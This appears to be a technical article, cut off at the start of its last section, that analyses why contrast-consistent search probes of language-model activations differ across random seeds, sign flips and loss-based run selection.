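# How contrast-consistent search probes vary from one random seed to another

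## How contrast-consistent search works and where chance enters

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) reads yes-or-no answers from a language model's internal state without learning from any correct answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* because a model's text can be false even when the model holds usable information about the truth. A model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and one trained to please human raters may produce errors that the raters miss. Human labels are unreliable in such cases, so a method that doesn't need them is attractive.

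CCS trains a small classifier on the model's activations, starting from a random vector. Two people using the same model, questions and code can therefore get different classifiers. Without labels, they have no direct way to tell which classifier to trust when the two disagree.

### Activations, probes and contrast pairs

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. The two models that appear most often in early work on CCS are UnifiedQA, which was trained to answer questions and has 1,024 numbers in each activation, and GPT-J, which was trained only to predict the next token and has 4,096. Each activation can be thought of as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

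A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. A linear probe multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the products and turns the total into a probability. Researchers usually fit the weights to labelled examples, but CCS fits them to contrast pairs. One such pair is the question "Are cats mammals?" followed by "Yes" and the same question followed by "No". For film reviews, the two answers might be "positive" and "negative". One text in each pair is true and the other is false, and CCS relies on that fact alone, without labels for which is which. Burns and colleagues feed both texts to the model and, by default, record the activation of the last token in the last layer.

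### Normalization

The two halves of a pair differ in two ways: one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. The ending is much the easier difference to find. To remove it, Burns and colleagues compute the mean activation of all the "Yes" texts and subtract it from each of them, then do the same separately for the "No" texts:

x̃⁺ = x⁺ − μ⁺ and x̃⁻ = x⁻ − μ⁻

Here x⁺ and x⁻ are the activations of the two halves, and μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the two means. After this step, the "Yes" and "No" texts no longer form separate clusters.

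They also rescale the activations, but it is unclear by how much. The appendix to their paper gives the divisor as the average norm (length) of the activations "times √d", where d is the number of dimensions. Read literally, this leaves vectors with a length on the order of 1/√d. If the √d is meant to multiply the result instead, the length is on the order of √d. The dot product of a random unit-length weight vector with an activation of length r typically has size r/√d, so the untrained probe's inputs to the probability function have a size around 1 with the longer vectors and around 1/d with the shorter ones. In UnifiedQA, 1/d is about 0.001, so with the shorter vectors almost every starting probability is close to 0.5.

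*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the rescaling step in yet another way, as division by the standard deviation of each half. *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, an unsigned list of faults in the released code, reports that the code rescales the length of whole vectors, which differs from the paper's description, and that the GitHub version does no variance normalization by default. Burns and colleagues consider the rescaling less essential than the centring, but according to the bug list it "matters a lot" once training includes even slight regularization (pressure towards small weights). Two replications that both claim to follow the original may therefore differ even if they use the same seed.

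### The loss and the prediction

The probe has a weight vector θ and a single extra number b, the bias. It computes

p(x̃) = σ(θ·x̃ + b)

where σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Write p⁺ for the probability that the "Yes" text is true and p⁻ for the probability that the "No" text is true. Training minimizes the sum of two terms:

consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

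confidence = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The unsupervised loss is this sum averaged over all the contrast pairs. Suppose the probe gives "Are cats mammals? Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "Are cats mammals? No" a probability of 0.2. The probabilities should add up to 1 but add up to 1.1, so the consistency term is 0.1², or 0.01. The smaller probability is 0.2, so the confidence term is 0.2², or 0.04, and the sum for this pair is 0.05.

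Both terms are needed because a probe can bring the consistency term to zero by outputting 0.5 for everything, or the confidence term to zero by outputting 0 for everything. Their sum is zero only if the probe assigns probability 1 to one member of every pair and 0 to the other.

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) makes the confidence term symmetric by using the square of the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. The original loss is 2 when the probe gives both halves of a pair probability 1 of being true, and 1 when it gives both probability 0. The symmetric loss is 1 in both cases, so loss values from the two versions are not directly comparable.

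A probe can also be trivial, giving nearly the same probability to every input. If the output is always p, the loss is p² + (2p − 1)². The derivative, 10p − 4, is zero at p = 0.4, where the loss is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, uses this minimum as a benchmark for trained probes. (The footnote with the derivation misprints the consistency term as (2p² − 1)².) A probe with a loss above 0.2 does worse on the CCS objective than a constant output of 0.4.

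To answer a question, Burns and colleagues average the two available estimates of "Yes":

p̃ = ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)]

In the cat example this gives ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85. Values above 0.5 count as one answer and values below 0.5 as the other. The loss does not determine which side means "Yes", so the reported accuracy figures use whichever of the two labellings is more accurate.

The average is above 0.5 exactly when p⁺ is larger than p⁻. Since the sigmoid always rises, that happens exactly when θ·(x̃⁺ − x̃⁻) is positive. The bias cancels out, and multiplying θ by a positive number doesn't change the sign, so the answers depend only on the direction of the weight vector θ. The loss also depends on the vector's length and on the bias, because both affect how close the probabilities come to 0 and 1. A nearly constant probe with a loss close to 0.2 can therefore still answer questions, and may answer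 them well, from tiny differences between p⁺ and p⁻.

### The training recipe and its random start

For each dataset, Burns and colleagues draw 1,000 examples with balanced labels, train on 60% of them and test on the remaining 40%. The exception is COPA, a small set of questions about cause and effect, which has only 500 examples. They usually train one probe on all the prompts for a dataset together. A prompt is a particular wording of the task. Each dataset has about nine, and they normalize each one separately.

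They then draw a random weight vector of length 1. They treat the bias as one more weight, attached to an extra input that always equals 1, so the random vector includes it. This start appears in the bug list as "weird", though a typical coordinate of a unit vector in 1,025 dimensions is about 0.03, so the bias begins close to zero. AdamW then adjusts the weights for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) at a learning rate of 0.01. AdamW is a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight and shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. They run this procedure from ten random starts and keep the run with the lowest unsupervised loss as the CCS probe. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) uses the same learning rate, number of epochs, number of final runs and rule for choosing among them.

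The starting vector can affect the outcome because the loss has more than one valley. Suppose θ, with zero bias, separates the pairs perfectly and with great confidence. Then −θ does too, with true and false swapped, and both have a loss near zero. The zero vector, halfway between them, assigns 0.5 to every statement and has a loss of 0.25. Gradient descent moves downhill from wherever it starts, so it can end in either valley. Logistic regression, the standard way to fit a linear probe to labels, avoids this problem because its loss has a single valley. The weight decay in AdamW is too weak to erase the effect of the starting vector. Roger gives the weight decay as the default of 0.01, which at a learning rate of 0.01 removes one ten-thousandth of a weight per step, or about 10% over 1,000 steps.

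Whether the starting vector is the only source of chance depends on the batch size, the number of pairs used in each step, because small random batches would add randomness at every step. The paper gives no batch size. The best available evidence is an undated walk-through, *discovering latent knowledge without supervision*, whose writer took much of the code directly from the paper's repository. There the batch size equals the number of training pairs, so an epoch is a single step that uses all of the data. The code shuffles the pairs first, but the loss is an average over all of them, so shuffling cannot change it beyond rounding error. If the original experiments ran the same way, a CCS run is a deterministic function of its starting vector once the data are fixed. However, the walk-through departs from the published recipe by using a learning rate of 0.001 and PyTorch's default starting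 weights instead of a unit-length vector.

Keeping one run out of ten also hides most of the variation, because the reader sees only one of the ten accuracy figures. Picking a seed this way is common for probes in general. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) trained each supervised probe from 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest loss on a separate validation set. Compared with the median seed, this lowered test loss by an average of 0.008 across probe designs, and the median reduction was only 0.003. But validation loss measures how well a supervised probe matches known labels, whereas CCS has only its own unsupervised loss, and a low value doesn't guarantee that the probe tracks truth.

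### Seeds, prompts and data

Published CCS results include several kinds of spread that are easily confused. Seed variation is the spread across runs that differ only in their starting vector, with the same model, layer, prompts, examples and train-test split.

The best-known figures for CCS, from the main table of Burns and colleagues, are an average accuracy of 71.2% with 3.2 in parentheses. The 3.2 is a standard deviation across prompts. They measured accuracy separately for each wording, took the standard deviation within each dataset and model, and averaged the results. The table gives the same kind of figure (6.1, after calibration) for zero-shot answering, which uses the model's own output probabilities and involves no probe or random start. The 3.2 indicates how much accuracy depends on the wording of a question, but it puts no bound on the difference between two seeds.

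Changing the data is a separate source of variation. To find out how few examples CCS needs, Burns and colleagues drew small training sets of 1, 2, 4 or more pairs, 32 times for each size, and averaged the accuracies. With a single pair, the results varied widely between datasets. That kind of spread reflects which pairs happened to be in the sample. A new train-test split has a similar effect because it changes both what the probe learns from and what it is tested on.

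A seed set in code may not control the probe's starting weights. The walk-through sets one seed for NumPy, which fixes the choice of reviews, and another for the train-test split, but neither controls PyTorch, which generates the starting weights. Rerunning the code therefore gives the same data but new starting weights. Schouten and Bloem measure seed variation directly by training probes from 30 random initializations on each of nine datasets and reporting the mean and standard deviation of accuracy across those runs.

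### Four ways to compare two runs

Accuracy is the most familiar measure, but it requires labels, which the researcher uses only for evaluation. It can also hide disagreement between probes. Two probes that each answer 80% of the questions correctly may agree on every question, or may differ on as many as 40% of them if they never get the same question wrong.

The unsupervised loss needs no labels, and it shows whether two runs met the training objective equally well. Runs with the same loss can still have quite different weights. Two runs can also have weight vectors that point in exactly the same direction, and so give the same answers, while one has a much lower loss because its vector is longer.

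The cosine between two probes' directions compares their weight vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Even a small cosine may indicate more similarity than chance would produce, because two random directions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.03 in 1,024 dimensions and about 0.016 in 4,096. Roger, who compares ten seeds this way, considers 0.4 quite large in such spaces. Probes with a low cosine can still give the same answers. Schouten and Bloem point out that training sets for probes often have fewer examples than the activations have dimensions, so the training data do not vary at all along some directions. Two weight vectors can differ widely along those directions and still classify every training question the same way.

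Prediction agreement is the share of questions on which two probes give the same answer. If two probes draw the same dividing line but one has true and false swapped, the raw share s can be near zero, so the corrected figure is the larger of s and 1 − s. This measure requires no labels and comes closest to what a user of CCS would want to know. In a reply to Roger's post, a co-author of the original paper wrote that, for their purposes, directions that divide the examples into roughly the same true and false groups would be more or less equivalent, however many there were.

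## Sign flips and how they affect reported accuracy

CCS can converge to either a correct probe or its negation, because its loss is nearly the same for both. The two probes have the same dividing line but swap true and false, so if the correct one scores 90%, the other scores 10%. Anyone who reports the accuracy of a CCS probe, or compares several runs, first has to decide which side of the line to call true.

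### What negation does to the loss

Reversing the sign of every weight and of the bias changes the sigmoid's input from z to −z. Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), every probability p becomes 1 − p. The consistency term for a pair is [p⁺ + p⁻ − 1]², and after the flip it is

[(1 − p⁺) + (1 − p⁻) − 1]² = [1 − p⁺ − p⁻]²

which is the same number, so this term never changes.

The original confidence term can change. Before the flip it is the square of the smaller probability, and afterwards it is the square of 1 minus the larger one. These are equal only when the two probabilities add up to 1, that is, when the pair is perfectly consistent. For any other pair, the difference works out as

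loss before − loss after = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)(1 − |p⁺ − p⁻|)

A probe that calls both answers true, with p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.8, has a consistency term of 0.7², or 0.49, and a confidence term of 0.8², or 0.64, so its loss is 1.13. Flipping its sign changes the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.2. The consistency term is still 0.49, but the confidence term falls to 0.01 and the loss to 0.50. The original loss therefore penalizes a probe much more for calling both answers true than for calling both false, although the two mistakes are equally inconsistent.

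*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a quirk of the formula, which favors probabilities near 0 but not those near 1. The paper introduced the symmetric confidence term that Schouten and Bloem later adopted. With this term, the loss in the example is 0.50 both before and after the flip, because the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is 0.1 in both cases. A constant output of 0.6 also gets the same loss as one of 0.4.

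With the symmetric term, a probe and its negation have exactly the same loss on any dataset. If one training run starts from a vector and another from its negation, their gradients and AdamW updates are equal and opposite at each step, so the runs end at opposite probes, apart from rounding error. Farquhar and colleagues draw the starting weights from a distribution centred on zero and start the bias at zero, which makes a vector and its negation equally likely starting points. Each seed therefore has an even chance of ending with either sign.

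The original CCS loss differs only slightly between a well-trained probe and its negation. With p⁺ = 0.98 and p⁻ = 0.01, for example, the flip changes the loss by 0.0003. Lowest-loss selection could still depend on differences of this size, but they reflect whether the probabilities in a pair add up to slightly more or less than 1, which has nothing to do with which answer is true. A good probe and its negation are equally good for the purposes of CCS, and which one a researcher gets depends on the seed.

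### Scoring by the better of two labellings

Burns and colleagues handle sign flips by computing test accuracy under both labellings and reporting the higher figure. Each reported accuracy therefore uses one bit of information from the test labels. This is harmless for a strong probe, since 10% accuracy clearly means that the probe found the dividing line but has the labels reversed, but it inflates the reported accuracy of a probe that has found nothing.

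Suppose a probe's answers are unrelated to the truth, so that each of n balanced test questions is a coin toss. Its accuracy has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. Taking the better labelling turns every result below 50% into an equally distant result above it, so the expected score is 50% plus the average distance from 50%:

expected score ≈ 0.5 + 0.4/√n

The 60/40 split leaves 400 test questions for most datasets, so chance-level probes average 52.0% reported accuracy when the better sign is chosen. COPA has only 200 test questions, which raises the average to 52.8%. With 400 questions, about one chance-level probe in twenty would score 54.9% or more. The inflation shrinks quickly as probes improve, and at a true accuracy of 55% it is less than a tenth of a percentage point for these datasets.

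These figures assume that the sign is chosen separately for each set of 400 answers. Each dataset has about nine wordings, and Burns and colleagues do not say whether they must all share one sign. If they must, and the answers to different wordings are independent, a chance-level probe has an expected score of about 50.7%. But the wordings share the same questions, so the expected score should fall between 50.7% and 52.0%.

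Reporting accuracy under the better of the two labellings also hides some seed variation. For probes that answer 400 questions independently at chance level, the standard deviation of raw accuracy is 2.5 percentage points, but it falls to 1.5 after the researcher picks the better labelling for each probe. When CCS fails on a dataset, its accuracy can therefore look slightly better than chance and more stable across seeds than it is. Picking the better labelling also inflates the accuracy of untrained random probes, so comparing them with CCS is fair only if the researcher does this for both.

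The distortion can be larger when a researcher applies one probe to several datasets. Suppose the probe is right 80% of the time on film reviews and 20% of the time on news topics. Choosing the sign separately for each dataset would produce two scores of 80%, and the probe would appear to transfer well. But a user who fixed the sign on the reviews would get four out of five news questions wrong.

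Schouten and Bloem must have used a different rule, because several of their accuracies are below 50%. The worst of 30 seeds scores 45% on one version of RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, and 49% on one version of SNLI, which has the same task but uses descriptions of pictures. Choosing whichever labelling scored higher on the reported data would have given 55% and 51%.

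The signs cannot have been left to chance. On statements about which country a city is in, the mean accuracy across the 30 seeds is 99% with a standard deviation that rounds to zero, so every run must have had the correct sign. If each run had even odds of getting the sign right, the probability of all 30 doing so would be about one in a billion.

The paper does not state its rule for choosing each probe's sign. One rule that would fit the results is to choose the sign using the labels of the training questions and then measure accuracy on held-out ones. Strong probes would then always get the correct sign, while chance-level probes would score above or below 50%. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) also reports an accuracy below chance, 46% on SNLI, for an unsupervised probe evaluated on held-out data. That probe comes from a CCS variant that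 looks for a plane in which the two halves of each pair are mirror images. Its loss contains the direction w only in the product wwᵀ, which is identical for w and −w, so the loss does not determine the sign.

Sign flips do not explain the poor runs in Schouten and Bloem. On one version of SNLI, the median seed scores 86% and the worst scores 49%. Flipping the worst probe would raise its accuracy to only 51%, so that probe did not learn the dividing line that the better runs found.

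### Correcting the sign before comparing runs

Uncorrected sign flips can make runs that learn the same direction up to sign look unrelated. Suppose six of ten runs learn direction u and the other four learn −u. Their average direction is 0.2u. Among the 45 pairs of runs, 21 have a cosine of 1 and 24 have a cosine of −1, so the mean cosine is about −0.07. Averaging predicted probabilities has the same problem, because a probe and its negation average to 0.5 on every question.

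For pairwise comparisons, the absolute value of the cosine is enough. To average directions, a researcher can pick one run as a reference and flip any run whose cosine with it is negative. The sign choice becomes arbitrary when the cosine is close to zero, which may happen even for probes that give similar answers. In that case, it is better to flip a run if it disagrees with the reference on more than half of the questions.

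Neither method needs labels, but both raise the baseline. Unrelated directions have a mean cosine of zero, but their mean absolute cosine is slightly positive. Two probes that guess independently on 400 questions have an expected agreement of 52.0% after correction, for the same reason that a chance-level probe scores 52.0%. Aligning the runs with each other also doesn't establish which sign is correct, since all ten may now label false answers as true.

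### Ways to fix the sign

Burns and colleagues suggest a way to determine the sign without labels. It uses two statements that the probe puts on opposite sides, such as "Cats are mammals" and "Paris is in Spain". If the probe has separated true from false, exactly one of them is true. Whichever it is, joining them with "and" gives a false statement, and joining them with "or" gives a true one. The side where the probe puts the "and" statement is therefore the false side.

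This works in principle because "and" treats truth and falsehood differently. The only logical relation CCS uses is negation, which swaps the two and so can't show which is which. But the test requires a model that evaluates compound statements correctly and a probe that still works on them. Burns and colleagues suggest the test but report no results for it.

Normalization can also undermine it. If the test statements are all "and" statements, they are all false, and subtracting their mean activation removes the component that marks them as false. Mixing in an equal number of "or" statements would avoid this, as would reusing the means from the original training data.

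In the 2023 workshop paper *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang tried to make CCS fully unsupervised by using the logic of "and" to choose the probe's sign. The abstract doesn't include how often this test picked the correct sign, so it is weak evidence that the method is reliable.

A few labels are a simpler solution. The researcher checks the probe on some questions with known answers and flips it if it gets most of them wrong. How many labels this takes depends on how accurate the probe is with the correct sign. For labelled questions drawn at random, the binomial distribution gives the following chances of choosing correctly:

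| Accuracy with the correct sign | 1 label | 5 labels | 25 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 71% | 71% | 85% | 99% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The middle row is close to the average accuracy that Burns and colleagues report for CCS. For a probe that accurate, 25 labels are nearly always enough to choose the sign, and the labeled questions can be separate from the ones used to measure accuracy. However, using labels means that CCS is no longer strictly unsupervised. CCS is also intended for questions that people cannot answer reliably, so the labels would probably have to come from easier questions, and the sign chosen on those might be wrong for the harder ones.

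An experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows why it matters which questions supply the labels used to fix a probe's sign. They took prompts about a character called Alice, who identifies the topics of texts, and completed each one with both of her possible answers to form a contrast pair. They then trained probes on the activations that these pairs produced in Chinchilla-70B, a large language model. Alice answers correctly except when the topic is a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies, and the researchers fixed each probe's sign using only the other half, where Alice is right. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random start, then gave Alice's wrong answers on the company texts. If the researchers had chosen the sign that gave the higher accuracy on the company texts alone, a probe that followed Alice perfectly would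 have scored 100% there instead of 0%, hiding the effect. In a real application, someone with labels only for the non-company texts would choose the correct sign for those and have no warning that the probe could be wrong about companies.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) choose the probe orientation with the higher AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Chance is 0.5, and flipping the probe changes an AUROC of A to 1 − A.

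AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks the statements, so the threshold between true and false doesn't affect it. This makes it useful for unbalanced data. In one task, probes learn to detect malicious computer commands from training sets in which half, 99% or all of the examples are safe. Centring the activations of a very unbalanced set can leave the zero point in the wrong place, which would distort accuracy but not AUROC.

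However, using this to fix the sign is the better-of-two rule with a different score. It picks the orientation that scores better on the labelled data, so a user without labels cannot use it to decide which one to trust. It also inflates the results of chance-level probes. With 200 true and 200 false statements, the expected AUROC of such a probe after choosing the better orientation is about 0.52. With only 4 malicious examples in a test set of 400, it would be about 0.62, because the ranking of so few examples varies widely by chance.

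## What the loss function allows

Two CCS runs that differ only by a sign flip split the questions into the same two groups, but the loss also permits probes that split them completely differently. Farquhar and colleagues prove that for any division of a set of questions into two groups, there is a probe that reproduces the division and has the lowest possible CCS loss.

### Any yes-or-no feature can have zero loss

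Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q. It might be 1 when the correct answer is "Yes", when the question has an even number of letters, or when a coin lands heads. Now define a probe that outputs

p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q)

The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence term is also zero. The total loss is therefore zero, and the averaged prediction equals h(q), whether or not h has anything to do with truth. For 600 questions, there are 2⁶⁰⁰ possible choices of h, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰.

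A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, because the sigmoid only approaches those values. A second theorem covers this case, using the symmetric confidence term. Under this theorem, any probe's outputs can be changed to match any list of desired answers without changing the loss. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the desired one, p⁺ becomes 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ becomes 1 − p⁻. If the probe gives "Are cats mammals? Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the "No" version 0.2, the new values are 0.1 and 0.8, and the symmetric loss is 0.02 in both cases. The total loss is an average over pairs, so it stays the same whichever pairs are changed. The sign flip from the previous section is the special case in which every pair changes.

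Burns and colleagues motivate CCS by arguing that truth has consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to have. The theorems show that the loss does not restrict the probe to those few features. If CCS tends to find truth, the reason must lie in the model's activations, the limits of a linear probe, or the path training takes.

### Why a linear probe is more limited

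Both theorems allow the probe to be any function of the text, so it can treat each question separately, as a lookup table would. A linear probe uses one weight vector for all the questions, and the only change from the second theorem that it can always make is to flip all its answers together. Farquhar and colleagues say explicitly that they prove the optimal probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. The probe that training finds depends on what they call inductive biases, meaning anything about the model, prompt or optimizer that favours one solution over others with an equally good loss.

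Suppose h in the formula for the perfect probe records whether a question mentions an animal. Both halves of a pair mention the same animal, so a direction that encodes only "animal" gives them the same value. The probe would label both halves true or both false, which is the worst possible result for consistency. To get a low loss, a linear probe needs a direction that is positive for animal questions ending in "Yes" and non-animal questions ending in "No", and negative for the remaining two combinations. No weighted sum of separate animal and ending directions has this pattern, so the model must already represent the combination for a linear probe to find it.

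Truth is a combination of the same kind. A completed text is true if the correct answer and the text's ending are both "Yes" or both "No". This combination is obviously useful to a language model, and the one about animals is much less so. That is the best reason to expect CCS to have far fewer solutions in practice than the theorem allows, but only experiments can check which combinations models represent. Farquhar and colleagues planted irrelevant features in prompts, and their results suggest that models represent some surprising combinations.

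Normalization does not remove these rival features. If half the questions mention animals, the combined feature is positive for half of the "Yes" texts and half of the "No" texts. Its average is the same in both groups, so subtracting each group's mean has no effect on it. Normalization also keeps the truth feature, for the same reason.

### An example with two features

A small artificial example shows how a linear probe can have several solutions. Suppose the activations have only two dimensions, one for sentiment and one for truth:

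x⁺ = (a·s, t) and x⁻ = −x⁺

Here s is 1 if the first answer is more positive than the second and −1 if it is more negative, and t is 1 if the first answer is true and −1 if it is false. The variables s and t are independent, and each takes its two values equally often. The number a sets how strongly the activations vary with sentiment compared with truth. The probe has no bias, and its weight vector has a fixed length k and makes an angle φ with the sentiment axis.

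The two halves are mirror images, so their probabilities always add up to 1 and only the confidence term matters. In half of the pairs s and t are equal, and in the other half they are opposite, which gives

loss(φ) = ½·σ(−k|a cos φ + sin φ|)² + ½·σ(−k|a cos φ − sin φ|)²

With a = 1 and k = 3, a probe along either axis has an input of 3 or −3 for every text, and its loss is σ(−3)², or about 0.002. A probe on the diagonal between the axes adds the two features. When they have the same sign, its output is close to 0 or 1, but in the half of the pairs where they have opposite signs, they cancel and it outputs 0.5. Each of those pairs has a loss of 0.25, so the average is 0.125. A probe that starts on one side of the diagonal has to cross this ridge to reach the other axis. The loss therefore has four minima: sentiment and truth, each with two signs.

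There are four combinations of s and t, and 16 ways to assign "Yes" or "No" to them, including "Yes" only when the answer is both positive and true. The arbitrary-feature theorem provides a perfect probe for each of the 16, but a linear probe in this plane can produce only four of them, which are the four minima.

*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* also analyses CCS with weights of a fixed length. It proposes that CCS roughly balances moving the halves of each pair far apart along the probe's direction against keeping their midpoints close to zero. In this example every midpoint is zero, and the mean squared distance between the halves is 4(a² cos² φ + sin² φ). When a = 1, that distance is the same in every direction, so it cannot explain the four separate minima. They exist because the confidence term penalizes each pair whose probabilities are near 0.5, even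 if the halves are far apart on average.

If sentiment varies more than truth, the ridge moves away from the sentiment axis. It lies where a cos φ = sin φ, at an angle of arctan(a). Every start below that angle leads to sentiment and every start above it leads to truth, so the sentiment basin covers a share of

arctan(a) / 90°

of the starting angles. With a = 2, this is about 70%. The share is the same in a space with thousands of dimensions if only these two vary, because a random starting vector is equally likely to point at any angle within their plane. Letting the length of the weights grow during training does not move the ridge either, as long as the steps are small.

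A single run with a = 2 therefore has about a 70% chance of finding sentiment, which is unrelated to truth and scores 50%, and about a 30% chance of finding truth, which scores 100%. The average over many seeds is 65%, although each run scores either 50% or 100%.

Schouten and Bloem describe a real dataset that resembles this example. They ranked directions in the activations of the language model Llama-2-7b by how strongly the two halves of each COPA pair moved in opposite ways. The top direction appears to track whether an answer describes something pleasant or unpleasant, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only a handful of questions with the most extreme values. The second direction gave the correct answer 70% of the time. The best of their 30 CCS seeds scored 68% and the median was 55%, as one might expect if most starting vectors led to directions other than truth.

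### What keeping the lowest loss does

EleutherAI, a research group that has worked on successors to CCS, says that CCS can vary a great deal between runs and may need many trials. Keeping the run with the lowest loss rules out bad runs that failed to minimize the loss, but not those that minimized it by finding another feature.

In the example with a = 2 and k = 3, the loss is 0.002 at the truth minimum and 0.000006 at the sentiment minimum. Choosing the probe with the lowest loss therefore keeps a sentiment probe whenever at least one run finds sentiment. It keeps a truth probe only if all ten runs find truth, which has a probability of 0.295¹⁰, or about 5 in a million. About 97% of batches of ten runs contain at least one perfect truth probe, which the researcher almost always discards.

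The result depends sharply on which feature varies more:

| Strength of sentiment relative to truth (a) | Single runs that find truth | Lowest-loss runs that find truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70% | over 99.99% |
| 0.9 | 53% | 99.95% |
| 1.1 | 47% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 30% | 0.0005% |

Single runs barely change as a goes from 0.9 to 1.1, but the selected probe goes from almost always right to almost always wrong. In every row, repeating the whole procedure would give nearly the same accuracy each time. Selection removes the visible variance by favouring the feature with the larger spread, whether or not that feature is truth. This adds to the pull towards high-variance directions that Schouten and Bloem measured in the training itself.

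In practice, selecting the run with the lowest loss is less clear-cut, because runs end with weight vectors of different lengths. With a = 2, a truth probe has the same loss as a sentiment probe if its weight vector is twice as long. Even so, stable accuracy after selection is no evidence that the individual runs agreed. Farquhar and colleagues report all 50 of their seeds because they wanted to know how robust the method was, which they could not have learned from the lowest-loss run alone.

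### More dimensions than training pairs

In the two-dimensional example, a linear probe can fit very few labelings. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so a linear probe can fit almost any labeling of a small training set.

Take the usual 600 training pairs from one prompt and the 4,096-dimensional activations of GPT-J. Pick any labeling of the 600 questions that contains at least one "Yes" and one "No". For each pair, choose a target number zᵢ that is positive for "Yes" and negative for "No", and look for weights that satisfy

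θ·x̃ᵢ⁺ = zᵢ and θ·x̃ᵢ⁻ = −zᵢ

Finding a probe that produces a given labeling means solving 1,200 linear equations in 4,096 unknowns. Centring makes the normalized "Yes" activations sum to zero and does the same for the "No" activations, so the targets for each set must also sum to zero. This rules out only labelings that give every training question the same answer, because in any other labeling a few large targets of one sign can balance many small ones of the other. Centring also leaves at most 1,198 independent equations. Unless the activations have further exact linear dependencies, a solution exists, and multiplying it by a large enough number brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

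A linear probe can therefore achieve nearly perfect training loss on almost all of the 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ labelings in the theorem. A probe with low training loss may only have memorized an arbitrary set of answers, so the low loss does not show that it has found truth, sentiment or any other feature the model represents.

Whether a probe can fit an arbitrary labeling depends partly on the amount of data. Burns and colleagues usually train on about nine prompts at once, which gives roughly 5,400 pairs and 10,800 equations, far more than the 4,096 unknowns, so an arbitrary labeling generally has no exact solution. But a probe can have a low loss without hitting exact targets, as long as each text is well on the correct side of the boundary. A linear classifier can usually achieve this for randomly placed points if there are fewer than twice as many points as dimensions. By that rule, 1,200 texts from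 one prompt are few enough even for the 1,024 dimensions of UnifiedQA, while 10,800 texts are too many for GPT-J. The rule is only a rough guide, because activations are not random points and different wordings of the same question are probably close together. Still, it suggests that memorization is a greater risk in replications that use a single prompt.

CCS can memorize its training pairs, but it does not necessarily do so. Burns and colleagues found that it often works well with very little data. With eight pairs, a linear probe could fit more than 250 different labelings, nearly all of them useless on new questions, so if training chose among them at random, test accuracy would be close to chance. The better explanation for CCS's performance is that gradient descent makes the fastest progress along directions where the two halves of a pair differ most, and that in many datasets these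 directions are related to truth.

### No finite minimum

The example fixes the length of the weights, but actual CCS training does not. Once a probe has every text on the correct side of its line, multiplying the weights by a number above 1 moves every probability closer to 0 or 1 and lowers the loss. In the example, a probe on the truth axis has a loss of 0.07 at length 1, 0.002 at length 3 and 0.000006 at length 6. Schouten and Bloem point out that the confidence term reaches its minimum only when the inputs to the sigmoid are infinite. A "minimum" of the CCS loss is therefore a direction in which the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, and training continues until the researcher stops it.

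AdamW changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate in each step. With a learning rate of 0.01, a weight can move by about 10 over 1,000 steps. Farquhar and colleagues trained for the same number of steps but used a learning rate of 0.001 on Chinchilla, which lowered the limit to about 1. Two such runs could be converging on the same direction and still end with different losses and, if their directions were still changing when training stopped, different answers.

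Weight decay can in principle stop the weights from growing. But at the default decay of 0.01, it would cancel a full-sized step only once a weight reached about 100, ten times as far as it can travel in 1,000 steps at the original learning rate. The number of steps is therefore the main limit in the original recipe, and the only one for Farquhar and colleagues, who set weight decay to zero. With stronger regularization, the scale of the activations would matter. If the activations are half as long, the weights must be twice as long to give the same probabilities, and a penalty on their squared length is four times as large. This may be why *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS* warns that variance normalization matters once there is any regularization.

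Part of the starting vector can also remain in the finished probe. The gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of the training activations, so plain gradient descent cannot change the weights along directions in which those activations do not vary. With 600 pairs in 4,096 dimensions, there are about 2,900 such directions, and they contain about 71% of the squared length of a random start. If two runs begin with random unit-length vectors and learn the same weights in the remaining dimensions, the probes give identical answers to every training question. Yet the cosine between them is only 0.59 if the learned part has length 1, and 0.93 if it has length 3. AdamW rescales each weight's step separately, so it can change the weights along these directions too, but the loss does not depend on the values they take there.

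### Four explanations for disagreement between runs

Two runs can disagree for at least four reasons, which lead to different predictions. In all the comparisons below, the researcher has already corrected for sign flips.

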